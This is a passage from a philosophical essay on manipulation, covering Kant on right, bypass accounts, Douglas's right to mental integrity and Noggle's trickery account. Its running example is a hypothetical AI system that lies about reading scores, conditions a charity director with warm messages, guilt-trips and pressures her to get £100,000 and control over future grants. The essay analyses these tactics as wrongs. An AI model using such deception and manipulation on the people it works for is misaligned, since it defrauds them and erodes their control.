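Renzo has a better reply. He concedes that Bianca is as autonomous, and as responsible for what she does, when Al deceives her as when a trick of the light misleads her. But he thinks Al has wronged her and therefore owes her something. If Clint can save his own life by killing either Al or Bianca, Renzo argues that he should kill Al, because Al has a duty to protect Bianca from the consequences of the mistake he caused. If killing Al would not save Clint, Bianca becomes liable to be killed, just as she would be if a trick of the light had caused her mistake.

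This reply makes manipulation look more like fraud, because Bianca, like a victim of fraud, has a claim against a particular person. By similar reasoning, if the charity's trustees could recover the £100,000 from either the director or whoever is responsible for the AI system, they should start with whoever is responsible for the system. But Al's trick is plain deception, so the example does not show that someone who had used only guilt or pressure would owe as much.

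Buss also denies that autonomous people would refuse to be manipulated. She argues that manipulation and deception are everywhere in human life and are often harmless or even valuable. Her main example is courtship. People falling in love may play hard to get or hide their less attractive habits for a while, and few would prefer a romance that began with full disclosure.

A Kantian can reply that if autonomous people would accept these forms of manipulation, they are not wrong. This reply is more convincing with an account of what people accept and why. Greenspan suggests one when she argues that manipulation is a problem because it sets up unfair terms of social exchange. Two people on a date both expect a little artifice and can both use it, whereas a director reading a report on school results expects none. Artifice has limits in courtship too. In one of Martin and Strudler's examples,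 Smith seduces Jones by lying about his love for her, which Jones would not normally accept as part of courtship.

If the reply is right, whether manipulation is wrong depends on what the two sides can expect of each other. Those expectations are easier to judge for dates and business deals, which have familiar conventions, than for conversations with an AI system.

### Ethics and right

Even if Kantians can answer Buss, it does not follow that manipulation violates anyone's rights. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), which consists of a Doctrine of Right and a Doctrine of Virtue, Kant separates duties of right from duties of virtue. He defines the subject of the Doctrine of Right (*The Science of Right* in an older English translation) as the principles of all the laws that external legislation could lay down. Duties of right concern how people's actions affect one another's freedom to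 pursue their own goals, and others may enforce them. Duties of virtue concern the principles and motives on which people act, and nobody can enforce those.

Varden (2010) stresses in *Kant and Lying to the Murderer at the Door* that Kant did not regard right as simply the enforceable part of ethics. Someone can therefore violate the Formula of Humanity, which belongs to Kant's general moral theory, without violating a duty of right.

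In the Doctrine of Right, Kant holds that everyone is born with a right to freedom, meaning independence from constraint by another person's choice, as far as this is compatible with the same freedom for everyone else. He infers that people may do anything to others that does not in itself diminish what is theirs (6:238). His examples include making statements and promises to them, even untrue or insincere ones, because "it is entirely up to them whether they want to believe him or not."

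On Varden's reading, this means listeners have no right to the truth. If they did, they could force a speaker to give up information that belongs to him. She finds only two kinds of lie that in themselves violate another person's right. One is defamation, which takes away a person's good name. The other is a lie told in negotiating a contract, which she calls "akin to stealing" because the liar gets something the other person would not have agreed to give without the lie.

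False Figures is a lie of the second kind. Kant classed gifts as contracts, so the lie about reading scores violates the charity's right even if the charity gets nothing in return for its £100,000. The system also lied to get permission to control future grants, which seems to violate the charity's right in the same way.

Now suppose that the system tells the director the same lie, that pupils gained eight months, but asks for nothing. She believes it, praises the programme at conferences and starts to rely on the system's advice. The system has gained influence over her and the people who listen to her. But she still has everything that belonged to her, so by Kant's standard the system has not violated her right. (If it had lied about a rival programme, it might have violated the rival's right to its reputation.) The lie may still be ethically wrong, although even the Doctrine of Virtue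 treats lying mainly as a breach of a duty to oneself.

Kant's distinction also separates the cases in which the system gets the money by other means. In Selected Truths, the charity agrees under false pretences, so it probably has a complaint of right. In Open Pressure, the system deceives no one, so the charity has no such complaint unless the calls amount to coercion. Guilt depends on whether the system hid the files.

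### The murderer at the door

An essay that Kant published in the same year may seem to contradict the passage at 6:238. The French writer Benjamin Constant had argued that nobody has a duty to tell the truth to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding. Kant replied that a householder who cannot avoid answering must not lie, even to save a friend. In the essay, included in *Kant's Critique of Practical Reason and Other Works on the Theory of Ethics*, he distinguishes between harming someone and wronging him. A truthful answer may lead to the friend's death, but Kant holds that it does not wrong the friend.

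As Varden reads the essay, the householder owes truthfulness to everyone, not to the murderer in particular. A lie does wrong "in general", because contracts and many ordinary dealings depend on people telling the truth. Mertens concludes in *On Kant's Duty to Speak the Truth* (2016) that Kant's position cannot be salvaged, but he too finds in it a strict legal duty, which Kant thought necessary for a state governed by law.

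If the duty is owed to everyone, a lie that only changes the director's opinion, unlike fraud, gives her no special complaint. But Kant says in the essay that a liar must answer before a civil court for the results of the lie, however unforeseen. So if the director believed the false figures and closed a better programme, whoever was responsible for the lie might have to answer for the closure.

### How far the right extends

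In *Force and Freedom* (2009), an influential modern defence of Kant's theory of right, Arthur Ripstein interprets the innate right to freedom as a right to independence, which means that nobody else may decide what purposes a person's means (her body, abilities and property) will serve. Other people violate her independence if they damage these means or use them without her permission, but not if they merely change the circumstances in which she uses them. If a rival opens a better shop across the street, her own shop may fail, but the rival has taken nothing that was hers.

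On this reading, an ordinary lie is more like the rival shop than theft, because the listener keeps all her means and decides for herself how to use them, although the liar has made it harder for her to decide well.

This has an odd result for Todd's man at the fork in the road, who earns a dollar by sending travellers to Minsk, which uses up their petrol and their afternoon. The travellers have no contract with him. Varden mentions asking for directions as one of the dealings that depend on truthfulness, but she counts a lie there as a wrong in general, not as a violation of the traveller's right.

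A Kantian could use cases like this to argue for a wider right. If independence means not having to serve another person's purposes without consent, the travellers have lost some of it, whether or not they made a contract. Kant would say they were free not to believe the man, but this freedom is of little use to someone who has no other way to find out the truth.

*The Duty of Veracity* (Wright, 2019) argues that lies which would in principle undermine rational trust in expert knowledge cut off people's access to that knowledge. Most people cannot test a medicine themselves, so they have fewer ways to pursue their own goals if they cannot trust the people who can. The director is in a similar position if only the system has the schools' records. A right against lies of this kind would protect her even if the system never asked for money.

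A right against misleading influence in general would be harder to justify. Varden notes, in a paper on free speech, that Kant strongly defended free speech, so one would naturally expect him to oppose legal limits on what private individuals say to one another in public. A right limited to lies that people cannot check would be easier to reconcile with free speech, but it would not cover Open Pressure, or a guilt trip in which nobody hides anything.

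Renzo's argument does not fill this gap on its own. He thinks manipulation is a distinct wrong, and he rejects the philosopher Sophie Gibert's view that it is wrong only when it infringes some other right. But if Kant is correct to separate ethics from right, someone could accept all of Renzo's premises and still deny that a court should order the money returned.

Conditioning is the hardest case for Kant's own argument, which assumes that listeners decide for themselves whether to believe what they hear.

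## Bypass accounts: influence that does not go through reason

Bypass accounts begin with cases like Conditioning, in which the person hardly seems to decide at all. Philosophers have interpreted "bypassing" someone's reasoning in at least four ways, and an interpretation that explains Conditioning may not explain Guilt or Open Pressure.

### Four versions of bypass

Taken literally, bypassing someone's reasoning means changing what she does without her reasoning playing any part. The usual example is subliminal advertising, in which a message to drink Coke appears too briefly for anyone to notice, and viewers go out and buy one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, subliminal messages, hypnosis and conditioning are almost certainly much less effective than people imagine, but they would be clear cases of manipulation if they worked that well. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten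 Rationality?* (Gorin 2014) cites a more drastic example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. A dean who wants an academic named Beth to work harder hires psychologists to brainwash her. They erase the values that were holding her back and give her more industrious ones.

Very little manipulation bypasses reason in this way. Tonya can still think about what to do under all ten of Irving's tactics, so none of them qualifies. Even Conditioning is not a pure case, because the director still opens the requests and knows roughly what she is approving.

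On a less demanding version, the influence only has to escape the person's notice. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum wrote in 2019 that "manipulation is hidden influence", meaning influence that someone is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Conditioning fits this definition well, since the director does not know that the warm messages follow a schedule. So does Selected Truths, if she has no easy way to learn about the other seven schools.

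Open Pressure does not fit, because the system tells the director what it is doing. Nagging, peer pressure and most guilt trips are also hard to miss. Radim Belohrad suggests that manipulators hide their intentions. This fits a false friend who gives self-serving advice, but not a teenager who openly nags her parents for a new phone.

The philosopher Joseph Raz's description of manipulation does not require anything to be hidden. He wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". On one reading, the manipulator brings something other than a reason into the person's deliberation. The director in Guilt deliberates, but she decides partly because of a feeling she has no reason to have. The difficulty is that harmless influences can work the same way. A photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet may tell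 a smoker nothing new and still frighten him into quitting.

Jason Hanna's version deals with the photograph by requiring that the influence make the person's deliberation *worse*. The smoker's fear may help him take a real danger seriously, while the director's guilt leads her to give weight to something that should not count. This version is the most promising of the four, and it is close to Renzo's view that manipulators make people fall short in responding to their reasons. But it needs a standard for better and worse reasoning, and Gorin's examples show how hard it is to find one.

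### Voters who reason from Scripture

In Gorin's *Election* case, Jones is running for US president and needs the votes of religious conservatives. He regularly quotes Scripture when he argues for his policies, although he is very sceptical about God and the Bible. Some religious conservatives vote for him because of the quotations.

Gorin thinks Jones has plausibly manipulated these voters without bypassing their reasoning. They hear the quotations, infer that he is like them, and treat this as a reason to vote for him. If they could not draw that inference, quoting Scripture would gain him nothing.

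A defender of bypass accounts could say that Jones *subverted* the voters' reasoning instead of bypassing it. Gorin considers several interpretations of "subverted". The simplest is that the manipulator creates a state of mind that interferes with clear thinking, as when officials frighten the public before introducing a bill that will increase their own power. But some manipulators only exploit an existing weakness. Gorin imagines a 90-year-old patient, Ms Jackson, who demands an expensive treatment that her doctor thinks is futile and does not intend to provide. To avoid upsetting her, he tells her that 10% of patients do not survive the treatment, instead of saying that 90% do. Both statements are true, but the first makes the treatment sound riskier, and she "refuses" it.

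The encyclopedia entry uses an analogy to argue that having to put the figure one way or the other does not by itself justify the doctor's choice. Passengers on a crowded subway train cannot avoid bumping into one another, but this does not entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival candidate out of the door.

Perhaps, then, subverting someone's reasoning means stopping it from doing its job, whoever is responsible for the weakness. But if that job is to help people act on their own beliefs and values, Gorin argues, some manipulation does not interfere with it. In one example, James stands to inherit money from his cousin Jacques, who believes that life would not be worth living if there were no God. James gives him the strongest arguments for atheism he can find, hoping that Jacques will kill himself. Jacques does, having reasoned correctly from what he believed.

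If the job is to lead people to what they *really* have reason to do, we can say that James subverted his cousin's reasoning, because Jacques was wrong about what makes life worth living. But Gorin has two cases in which the target gets even this right:

- *Trust Me.* A man plans to tell a friend an enormous lie in two months' time. To win her trust, he spends the two months giving her sensible advice and sound arguments. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie.
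- *Global Warming.* A presidential candidate named Green cares only about cutting greenhouse gas emissions, which she knows will not win her the election. On every other issue she adopts whatever position the polls favour and argues for it well. Gorin lets us suppose that these popular policies are also the right ones.

Gorin concludes that people can manipulate others using nothing but good reasons. In a later paper he therefore located the fault in the manipulator's method instead of the target's reasoning, describing manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". On this account Green is manipulative even though her arguments are good, because she would have argued just as hard for bad policies if they had been more popular. Michael Klenk has since proposed that carelessness about reasons is enough.

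However, the man in *Trust Me* conceals why he is being so helpful, and Green conceals how little she cares about most of her platform. Anyone who considers them manipulators may be reacting to this concealment, not to the good reasons they give. It is also harder to say what right Green infringed if her supporters voted for good policies because the policies were good.

### Too strict or too loose

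These examples leave bypass accounts with a dilemma. Read strictly, they cover subliminal messages and brainwashing but miss most of what people ordinarily call manipulation, including guilt trips, nagging and Jones's quotations. If they are widened to cover any influence that is not rational, graphic health warnings count as manipulation, and so does dressing up for an interview. A candidate wears a suit to make a good impression, but what he wears on one day is little evidence of what he will be like at work. Some moral arguments would also count, such as asking a bully to imagine how his victim feels.

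We could define reason more broadly, so that fearing a real danger counts as rational. Health warnings that frighten people would then be acceptable. But we would have to decide which emotional appeals are rational, and the idea of bypassing reason was supposed to help us decide that.

The dilemma is a serious problem for *defining* manipulation as bypassing reason. It does not rule out the more modest claim that some ways of bypassing a person's reasoning violate her rights, even if they have little in common with guilt trips and nagging.

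### Douglas's right against mental interference

The Oxford philosopher Thomas Douglas argues in *Protecting Minds* (2026) that people have a right against interference with their minds, like their right against interference with their bodies. Other writers often call this a right to mental integrity. Douglas made part of the case in *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference* (2024), where he uses "right" for any pro tanto duty owed to a particular person.

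Douglas does not offer this as a theory of manipulation, and he doubts that manipulation is unified enough for there to be a single right against it. He also thinks someone can interfere with a person's mind without manipulating them. If a neuroscientist secretly changes a woman's beliefs by stimulating her brain, he has interfered with her mind even if her new beliefs are true and reasonable. Under some theories, this is not manipulation, because she has not ended up with a faulty belief.

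Douglas argues from cases about Lucien, who has been feeling gloomy and will not see a counsellor. Each case rules out one possible explanation of why it is wrong to cheer him up by force.

1. *Brain Stimulation.* While Lucien is asleep, his housemate puts electrodes on his head and stimulates the mood centres of his brain. His mood improves for a week. This seems wrong, perhaps because it reduces his control over his mood.
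2. *Tumour.* Lucien's gloom comes from a brain tumour, and he can do nothing about it. The housemate takes away no control but still seems to wrong him. Maybe the problem is that Lucien's mood is now partly someone else's doing.
3. *Spiked Coffee.* A barista has been drugging Lucien's coffee to make him gloomy, so his mood was already someone else's doing. The stimulation still seems wrong. It might be wrong because it affects how he will think and what he will decide to do.
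4. *Dream Modulation.* The barista's drug makes Lucien gloomy only in certain dreams, in which he lies on his back watching clouds. He never remembers them. The stimulation makes the dreams a little less gloomy and has no effect on his waking life. Douglas thinks that the housemate still wrongs him, at least mildly. This could be because of what the housemate does to his body.
5. *Mentally Inert Neuromodulation.* The housemate causes an equally large physical change in Lucien's brain, but it has no effect on his mind. Douglas finds this less serious than changing the dreams, or at least wrong in a different way.

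The last two cases involve similar interference with Lucien's body, so a right over his body cannot explain why they seem different. Douglas infers that Lucien also has a right over his mind.

The inference depends on how readers react to dreams that nobody remembers, and some will not react strongly. *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity* (Douglas and Forsberg 2021) gives a simpler pair of cases. A barista thinks a customer looks wheezy and slips a mild asthma drug into his coffee, which helps him breathe for a few hours. Another barista thinks her customer looks sad and slips in a mild antidepressant, which lifts his mood for a few hours. The effects on the body are about equally large, but the antidepressant seems worse, or wrong in a different way. It may seem worse only because people care more about their moods than about a slight wheeze, but that is also a reason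 to give moods some protection of their own.

### Owning one's mind

Douglas's second argument is that people own themselves, so they own their minds, and therefore they have a right against interference with their minds. This argument should appeal to libertarians, who already believe in self-ownership.

But it may assume what it is supposed to prove. Owning something includes a claim that others leave it alone, so anyone who doubts that people have a right against mental interference will also doubt that people own their minds, at least in a sense that includes that right.

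Douglas's earlier work suggests two replies. One is an argument from consistency, which he and Forsberg develop from the work of Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel. Many people accept that self-ownership gives them rights over their bodies because the body is the self, part of it, or closely connected to it. The mind is at least as closely connected to the self, and on some views it is the self. Someone who accepts rights over the body on this basis therefore needs a reason to deny rights over the mind. The argument starts from a right that most people already accept instead of simply asserting that they own their minds, but it will not persuade anyone who rejects self-ownership altogether. Douglas and Forsberg, who were discussing a legal right, were not convinced that it succeeded.

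The other reply is that the argument from cases does not involve ownership. In the 2024 paper, Douglas leaves open whether the right is fundamental or derives from another right. If the cases are convincing, the self-ownership argument is needed only to explain a right that people already have grounds to accept.

People do not choose most of the thoughts that occur to them, so one may also doubt whether they can own minds they barely control. *The Mystery of Mental Integrity* (Zohny, Lyreskog and colleagues, 2023) compares the mind to a factory whose owner cannot control each item it makes, but who still loses something important if other people interfere with the items or choose the raw materials. The analogy is helpful, but other people supply much of the raw material of anyone's thoughts simply by talking to her. We cannot tell from ownership alone which of these contributions count as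 interference.

### What the right covers

In the 2024 paper, Douglas relied on a narrow sufficient condition for interference, namely changing someone's mental states by purely physical means, such as drugs or electrodes. He suspected that some interference doesn't meet this condition. Suppose the housemate brightens Lucien's dreams by playing a buzzing sound that Lucien unconsciously associates with good news. This works through a mental process, but it also seems to be interference. But a right against every influence that bypasses reasoning would forbid wearing perfume on a date.

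*Protecting Minds* has a condition that falls between these two. According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'* (2026), the right protects people against actions that

- significantly alter their mental states, and
- work through processes that are insensitive to the reasons that bear on the alteration.

Telling someone that rain is forecast changes her belief through a process that is sensitive to reasons. If she learned that the forecast was last week's, she would change her mind again. A drug that made her expect rain would do so whether or not rain was likely.

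The clearest infringements are drugs and brain stimulation without consent, but Douglas also includes some psychological methods, such as subliminal images and conditioning. One of his examples is the loot box, a computer-game package with random contents, which players can often buy with real money. Kotaku's *Loot Boxes Are Designed to Exploit Us* connects loot boxes to the psychologist B. F. Skinner's experiments on conditioning animals. Unpredictable rewards can strengthen the urge to open another box whether or not it is likely to be worth its price. A player who understands this and chooses to play anyway may have waived the right, but that is less plausible for a child.

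The condition deals with part of the strict-or-loose dilemma. A graphic health warning can pass, because a smoker's fear of disease responds to evidence about what smoking does. Perfume is harder, because attraction can be more than a trivial change and may have little to do with reasons. Sean Aas proposes a right to mental integrity that allows influences authorised by consent or by social conventions with moral authority, in an abstract for the Society for Applied Philosophy's *Annual Conference 2026*. This would explain why perfume is acceptable on a date, where both people expect it.

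Aas's right might also cover Open Pressure. His examples are high-pressure sales tactics, which he thinks can overwhelm people's mental defences without deceiving or coercing them. He agrees with Gibert that bypassing someone's reasoning, or even making it worse, is not always wrong, so he argues that the wrong is crossing a boundary without authorisation. Douglas's condition is less likely to apply to Open Pressure, because the director is responding to a real reason when she gives in.

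### Conditioning and Guilt

Conditioning is the version of the charity case that best fits Douglas's right. The system rewards the director for approving quickly, whether or not the request is good, so her habit of approving without reading grows regardless of whether she has reason to approve. A single thank-you message would be harmless, though, and a pupil's drawing might even be evidence that a grant did some good. The director might also reasonably come to trust a system whose small requests were always sensible.

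The change is also significant because the director's habit of checking requests affects every grant she makes. In a 2026 blog post, *Thomas Douglas's "Protecting Minds"*, Douglas suggests that interfering with a mental state may be worse the more important that state is, and that a state can be important because many others depend on it.

So Conditioning has the first mark of a wrong like fraud, because it infringes a particular person's claim-right. The second mark, vitiated consent, does not follow automatically. If a man shoves a shopkeeper in the morning and buys a newspaper from her in the afternoon, the shove does not invalidate the sale. But the system used the interference to get the director's approval, so that approval should not count as valid consent, just as a donor's signature on a cheque should not entitle a man to her money if he spiked her drink to get it.

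If her consent is invalid, the recipient owes the charity £100,000, which is the third mark. Whoever is responsible for the system also owes the director something. Repaying the charity would leave her habit in place, so they should at least tell her about the schedule and stop the messages. This matters even more for the system's authority over future grants, because she is unlikely to take that authority back while she still approves everything the system sends.

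The fourth mark, justified enforcement, is less certain. Douglas's definition of a right does not require that enforcing it be justified, and a general law against conditioning might apply to loyalty cards as well as loot boxes. A court deciding only whether this payment should be returned would face an easier question, and the doctrine of undue influence might already let it order the return.

Guilt is harder to classify. Suppose the director feels guilty because she thinks her refusal closed the library, and the system has hidden the files showing that it closed for other reasons. She would probably feel better if she saw them. Her guilt is sensitive to reasons, but she lacks the facts, so this does not look like mental interference. Now suppose she has read the files and knows she did nothing wrong, but the system mentions the children so often that she feels guilty anyway. Her guilt no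 longer responds to the relevant reasons, and if it is strong enough, the system may have infringed her right.

The Kantian test of possible consent gave the opposite result in each case.

Even if the system infringed her right by keeping her guilt alive, it is doubtful that the Guilt case has the other three marks. People often give money out of guilt they should not feel, and they usually cannot claim it back when the feeling fades. To justify a refund, the charity would have to show that the system's campaign caused the guilt and that the guilt seriously impaired her judgment. A court would find it difficult to distinguish such a campaign from a legitimate emotional appeal.

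### Battery and fraud

Douglas's right looks more like the right against battery than the right against fraud. Battery is the legal wrong of touching someone without consent or another justification. Douglas and Forsberg imagine an intruder who injects a sleeping person with a tiny amount of sterile saline. The saline has no noticeable effect and the intruder gains nothing, but he still wrongs her by interfering with her body. They quote a medical law textbook, according to which touching someone without consent is *prima facie* unlawful "however benevolently" it is done.

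Fraud is different, because it requires reliance and a loss. Suppose the charity's system sends the director warm messages for months and then shuts down before it makes either large request. The charity has lost nothing and has no agreement to cancel. But on Douglas's view, the system has already interfered with the director's mind, and she has a complaint about that.

The comparison with battery also explains why good intentions are not a defence. The barista with the antidepressant only wants her customer to feel better. *Enslaving Minds* (2025) discusses another approach, in which an influence may infringe freedom of thought because it *exploits* a person's mental weaknesses. If exploiting people means getting some advantage from them, this approach would not explain what the barista did wrong.

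A battery can still be part of a wrong that involves money. A mugger who knocks a man down and takes his wallet commits both battery and theft, and returning the wallet makes up only for the theft. When Conditioning succeeds, the director's complaint and the charity's are separate in the same way.

But the right against mental interference does not clearly cover False Figures, the benchmark for fraud. The director believes the false average because the system appears to have given her evidence for it, and she would stop believing it if she saw the records. In the 2024 paper, Douglas counted deception among the borderline cases of interference. His later condition seems to exclude an ordinary lie like this, because the director's reasoning is working normally on a false premise.

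## Trickery accounts: leading a person into a mistake

Trickery accounts are modeled on lies like this one. On these accounts, manipulating someone means leading her into a mistake, most familiarly a false belief. Some early versions counted little besides false beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a 1980 test by the political theorist Robert Goodin, who asked whether an influence is deceptive and whether it goes against the presumed will of the person influenced. Under this test, a guilt trip that hides nothing would pass as harmless.

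### Falling short of a norm

Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) offers a broader account. (Noggle also wrote the encyclopedia entry.) The paper opens with eight examples. They include a swindler who poses as a police officer to get someone's savings, an adult who sulks until a friend gives in, and the students of B. F. Skinner, who are said to have conditioned him to lecture from the hallway by paying attention only when he stepped towards the door. Some of the eight involve deception and some do not. Noggle thinks they are all attempts to lead someone astray. People try to keep their beliefs, desires and emotions in line with certain norms, and a manipulator tries to make them fall short:

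- *Beliefs* should be true. When someone makes a decision, she should also attend to the true beliefs that are relevant to it, and not to others.
- *Desires* should match what the person believes she has reason to do. Temptation works against this norm, and so does conditioning when it makes a lecturer want to move towards the door for no reason.
- *Emotions* should suit the situation, and they should draw attention to whatever matters most in it.

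A lie is an attempt to make someone violate the first norm, so lying is one kind of manipulation among several.

Noggle's main illustration is Iago, the villain of Shakespeare's *Othello*, who wants Othello to believe that his wife, Desdemona, is unfaithful. Iago does much of this without outright lying. He drops hints, and once Othello is suspicious, Desdemona's handkerchief in another man's possession looks like proof. Iago also stokes Othello's jealousy until Othello kills Desdemona. Jealousy would be appropriate only if she had been unfaithful, so Iago has given Othello a faulty emotion as well as a false belief.

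A guilt trip works in a similar way. In one of Noggle's examples, Mary has to cancel a picnic with Peter and Paul. Peter has reason to be disappointed, but Paul, who secretly dislikes Mary, tries to make him angry with her. Likewise, the system in Guilt tries to turn the director's reasonable regret about the library into guilt.

This account can separate guilt trips from harmless appeals to emotion, which bypass accounts struggled to do. For Noggle, the same method can be manipulative or not, depending on which direction the influencer is trying to move someone. It is not manipulative to describe starving children vividly so that a listener will take their suffering as seriously as it deserves, or for a psychologist to use conditioning to help a patient want what the patient already believes is best. But the account needs a standard for which emotions are appropriate and which facts are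 relevant, and Noggle admits that reasonable people often disagree about both.

### Whose standard counts?

Noggle considers three standards: the correct one, the target's and the influencer's. He chooses the influencer's. On his view, a person acts manipulatively if she tries to make someone fall short of what *she* thinks the norms require, even if she is wrong about them.

He gives two reasons. First, lying works this way, since a speaker lies by asserting what he does not believe, whether or not it is true. Second, a rule against manipulation is of little use to people who cannot tell when they are breaking it. They may not know what is really appropriate or what the other person considers appropriate, but they can know whether they are trying to lead her astray. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* notes that the definition also has the advantage of avoiding difficult debates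 about autonomy and practical rationality.

The two standards give different results when the influencer is a sincere fanatic. A preacher might sincerely believe that the world will end in June and frighten a widow into giving her savings to his church. By his own standard, he has made her as afraid as she should be, so on Noggle's view he has not manipulated her. Jason Hanna, who prefers an objective standard, could call this manipulation, because the preacher has made her much more afraid than she should be. Noggle accepts that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear, his own example, is not a manipulator. He says that such a man may be worse than one, because he holds the views that a cynic only pretends to hold. Anne Barnhill suggests that ordinary usage is inconsistent on this point.

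Both standards are useful for comparing manipulation with fraud. A con man who preaches the same sermon without believing it has done something that the sincere preacher has not, and the law of fraud also treats a liar differently from someone who makes an honest mistake. But the widow is equally frightened in both cases, and her reasons for giving are equally bad. The influencer's standard is better for deciding whether someone acted wrongly, and the correct standard is better for deciding whether her gift should stand.

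Barnhill's definition resembles Noggle's but adds a condition about self-interest. She says manipulation makes someone fall short of the norms in ways that are "typically not in her self-interest", or are likely not to be in the present context. Suppose a coach exaggerates a runner's chances before a race. The runner's belief is false, so on Noggle's definition the coach has manipulated her. But such overconfidence usually helps runners, so Barnhill can say he has not manipulated her.

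The clause brings manipulation closer to fraud, which requires a loss. It fits the charity less well, because the director is spending someone else's money. If Selected Truths persuades her to fund a weak programme, the charity and the children it might have helped are worse off, but she may not be. Barnhill can reply that being misled is typically bad for people, but to explain the charity's complaint we must consider its interests as well as hers.

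### Nagging and emotional blackmail

Some common forms of manipulation do not seem to involve any trick. If Irving tells Tonya that he will end their friendship unless she does what he wants, and he means it, her belief about what will happen is true and it is reasonable for her to be upset. A teenager who nags her parents for a phone hasn't misled them either.

Noggle's 1996 paper tries to explain sulking with the norm about attention. Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing a restaurant, and it is Gretel's turn. Hansel sulks, hoping that her sympathy will make his wishes seem more important than they should be that night. This explanation works if Gretel gives in out of sympathy. But if she gives in because she does not want to have dinner with someone who is sulking, she is responding to a relevant fact about the evening.

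Other philosophers have therefore described some manipulation as pressure. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King discuss a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced he should take it, but he agrees in order to stay on good terms with the doctor. The doctor has used more than persuasion but has not coerced him. Joel Feinberg similarly placed manipulation on a spectrum of force that runs from outright compulsion to simple requests.

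However, the amount of pressure does not determine the kind of influence. *An Elusive Concept* compares a gang member who threatens to beat someone up unless he hands over his shoes with a rich man who likes toying with people and offers a million dollars for them. The million dollars may be much harder to refuse, but only the threat is coercive, and only the rich man gets valid consent. Most philosophers who write about pressure also say only that *some* manipulation works through it, so they still need to explain what manipulating someone by sulking has in common with manipulating them by lying.

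### The Mistake Account

Noggle answers that people who give in to manipulative pressure are making a mistake too. He argued for this in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) and developed it into what he calls the Mistake Account in his book *Manipulation: Its Nature, Mechanisms, and Moral Status* (2025).

Suppose the teenager's parents believe that a phone would be bad for her and that putting up with the nagging would be better than giving in. They buy the phone anyway, to have a quiet evening. They have acted against their own judgment about what is best, which philosophers call akrasia, or weakness of will. A review of Alfred Mele's *Backsliding* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* describes a similar case. Jack takes into account how much fun a party would be and judges that he ought to stay home and study, but he goes to the party.

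Noggle thinks manipulative pressure always works by causing a mistake. If an influencer offers someone so much that agreeing becomes her best option, she makes no mistake by agreeing. If he threatens her with something so bad that agreeing becomes her least bad option, he has coerced her. Any other pressure can succeed only if she reacts to it more strongly than it deserves. On his view, then, all manipulation introduces a mistake, with tricks producing a faulty belief, desire or emotion and pressure producing a faulty choice.

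In *An Elusive Concept*, Shlomo Cohen doubts that people who give in to manipulative pressure are always weak-willed. He uses Barnhill's example of a couple discussing whether to take their children camping, which only one of them wants to do. That parent calls out, "Hey kids! Who wants to go on a camping trip?" The children cheer, and the reluctant parent correctly judges that it is now better to go than to disappoint them. The question was manipulative, but the reluctant parent made no mistake by agreeing.

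Noggle could reply with a distinction from his early paper, where he set aside cases in which someone changes a person's circumstances instead of changing her mind directly. He suggested calling these cases "maneuvering" and compared the difference to that between herding sheep and riding a horse. But Cohen points out that Noggle has since counted some changes of circumstances as manipulation, such as putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria. If he includes the cafeteria, it is hard to see why he should exclude the camping trip.

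In another of Cohen's examples, someone cannot decide even though one option is clearly best by her own standards. A friend, worried that the option will disappear, badgers her until she shouts that she will take it. She has done what she thinks best, so she has not been weak-willed. Noggle could say that she still made a mistake, because she chose out of irritation rather than for the reasons that supported the choice. This seems a fair reply, but it places the mistake in her reasons for choosing rather than in the choice itself, which brings Noggle's account close to Renzo's.

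Cohen also thinks it can be healthy to give way to other people's pressure even when that does not look like the best choice. People misjudge things, and those around them sometimes see what they have missed but cannot explain it at the time. Someone who never gave way would be hard to live with and often wrong. This reasoning applies to families and friends, but it gives a director less reason to give way to a system whose only aim is to get her approval.

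The camping trip is the strongest of these objections. In his encyclopedia entry, Noggle says it remains to be seen whether his claim about akrasia will convince people.

### Mistakes and control

Cohen thinks a better sign of manipulation is that the manipulator gains control of someone by figuring out how her mind works and using that knowledge. His earlier paper, *Manipulation and Deception* (2018), distinguished manipulation from deception by the method used to produce a false belief. Two of his later examples show that control and mistakes don't always occur together.

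In one example, a beggar follows a family until they enter an expensive chocolate shop. He has noticed that the father will find it hard to refuse there, in front of his children and with his hand already in his pocket. The father gives him money. The gift is consistent with the father's values and he makes no mistake, but the beggar has planned the encounter.

In the other, which Cohen adapted from *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* (2023), a passer-by asks a grumpy man named Smith whether the street leads to the market. Smith knows that answering might lead to a conversation, so he lies and says he has no idea. He gives no thought to how the passer-by's mind works and wants nothing from him except to be left alone. Cohen thinks this is deception without manipulation. Todd had a similar suspicion about the travellers sent to Minsk.

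These examples suggest an objection to the moral side of the trickery account as well. Suppose the director misreads a table of results through carelessness. She will probably be annoyed with herself. If she learns that someone designed the table to make her misread it, she may feel violated. Her mistake is the same in either case, so the badness of making mistakes cannot explain the difference. Cohen's idea of control can explain it, because in the second case someone else was steering her.

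Noggle's 1996 paper offers a different explanation of why manipulation is wrong. Noggle thinks that deliberately leading someone astray degrades her, because it works against the aims of having true beliefs and acting on good reasons, which she has simply as a rational and moral agent. This makes manipulation pro tanto wrong, since he allows that other considerations may justify it. The explanation is plausible, but it relies on what the manipulator is trying to do to her and not on how bad the mistake is. It is therefore a Kantian explanation added to a different definition of manipulation.

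It also does not help the father in the chocolate shop, since nobody led him into a mistake. He might be irritated to learn that the beggar had followed him, but it is hard to see why he should get his money back. If he should not, Cohen's example counts against the trickery account as a definition of manipulation, but not against using it to identify wrongs that resemble fraud.

### Trickery compared with fraud

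*Othello* also contains a fairly ordinary fraud. Roderigo, who is in love with Desdemona, gives Iago jewels to pass on to her. Iago keeps them but tells Roderigo that she has received them, then uses this mistaken belief to get more out of him. This is a kind of trickery, and it is easier to describe as a trick than as a way of bypassing Roderigo's reason. But most trickery lacks at least one element of fraud.

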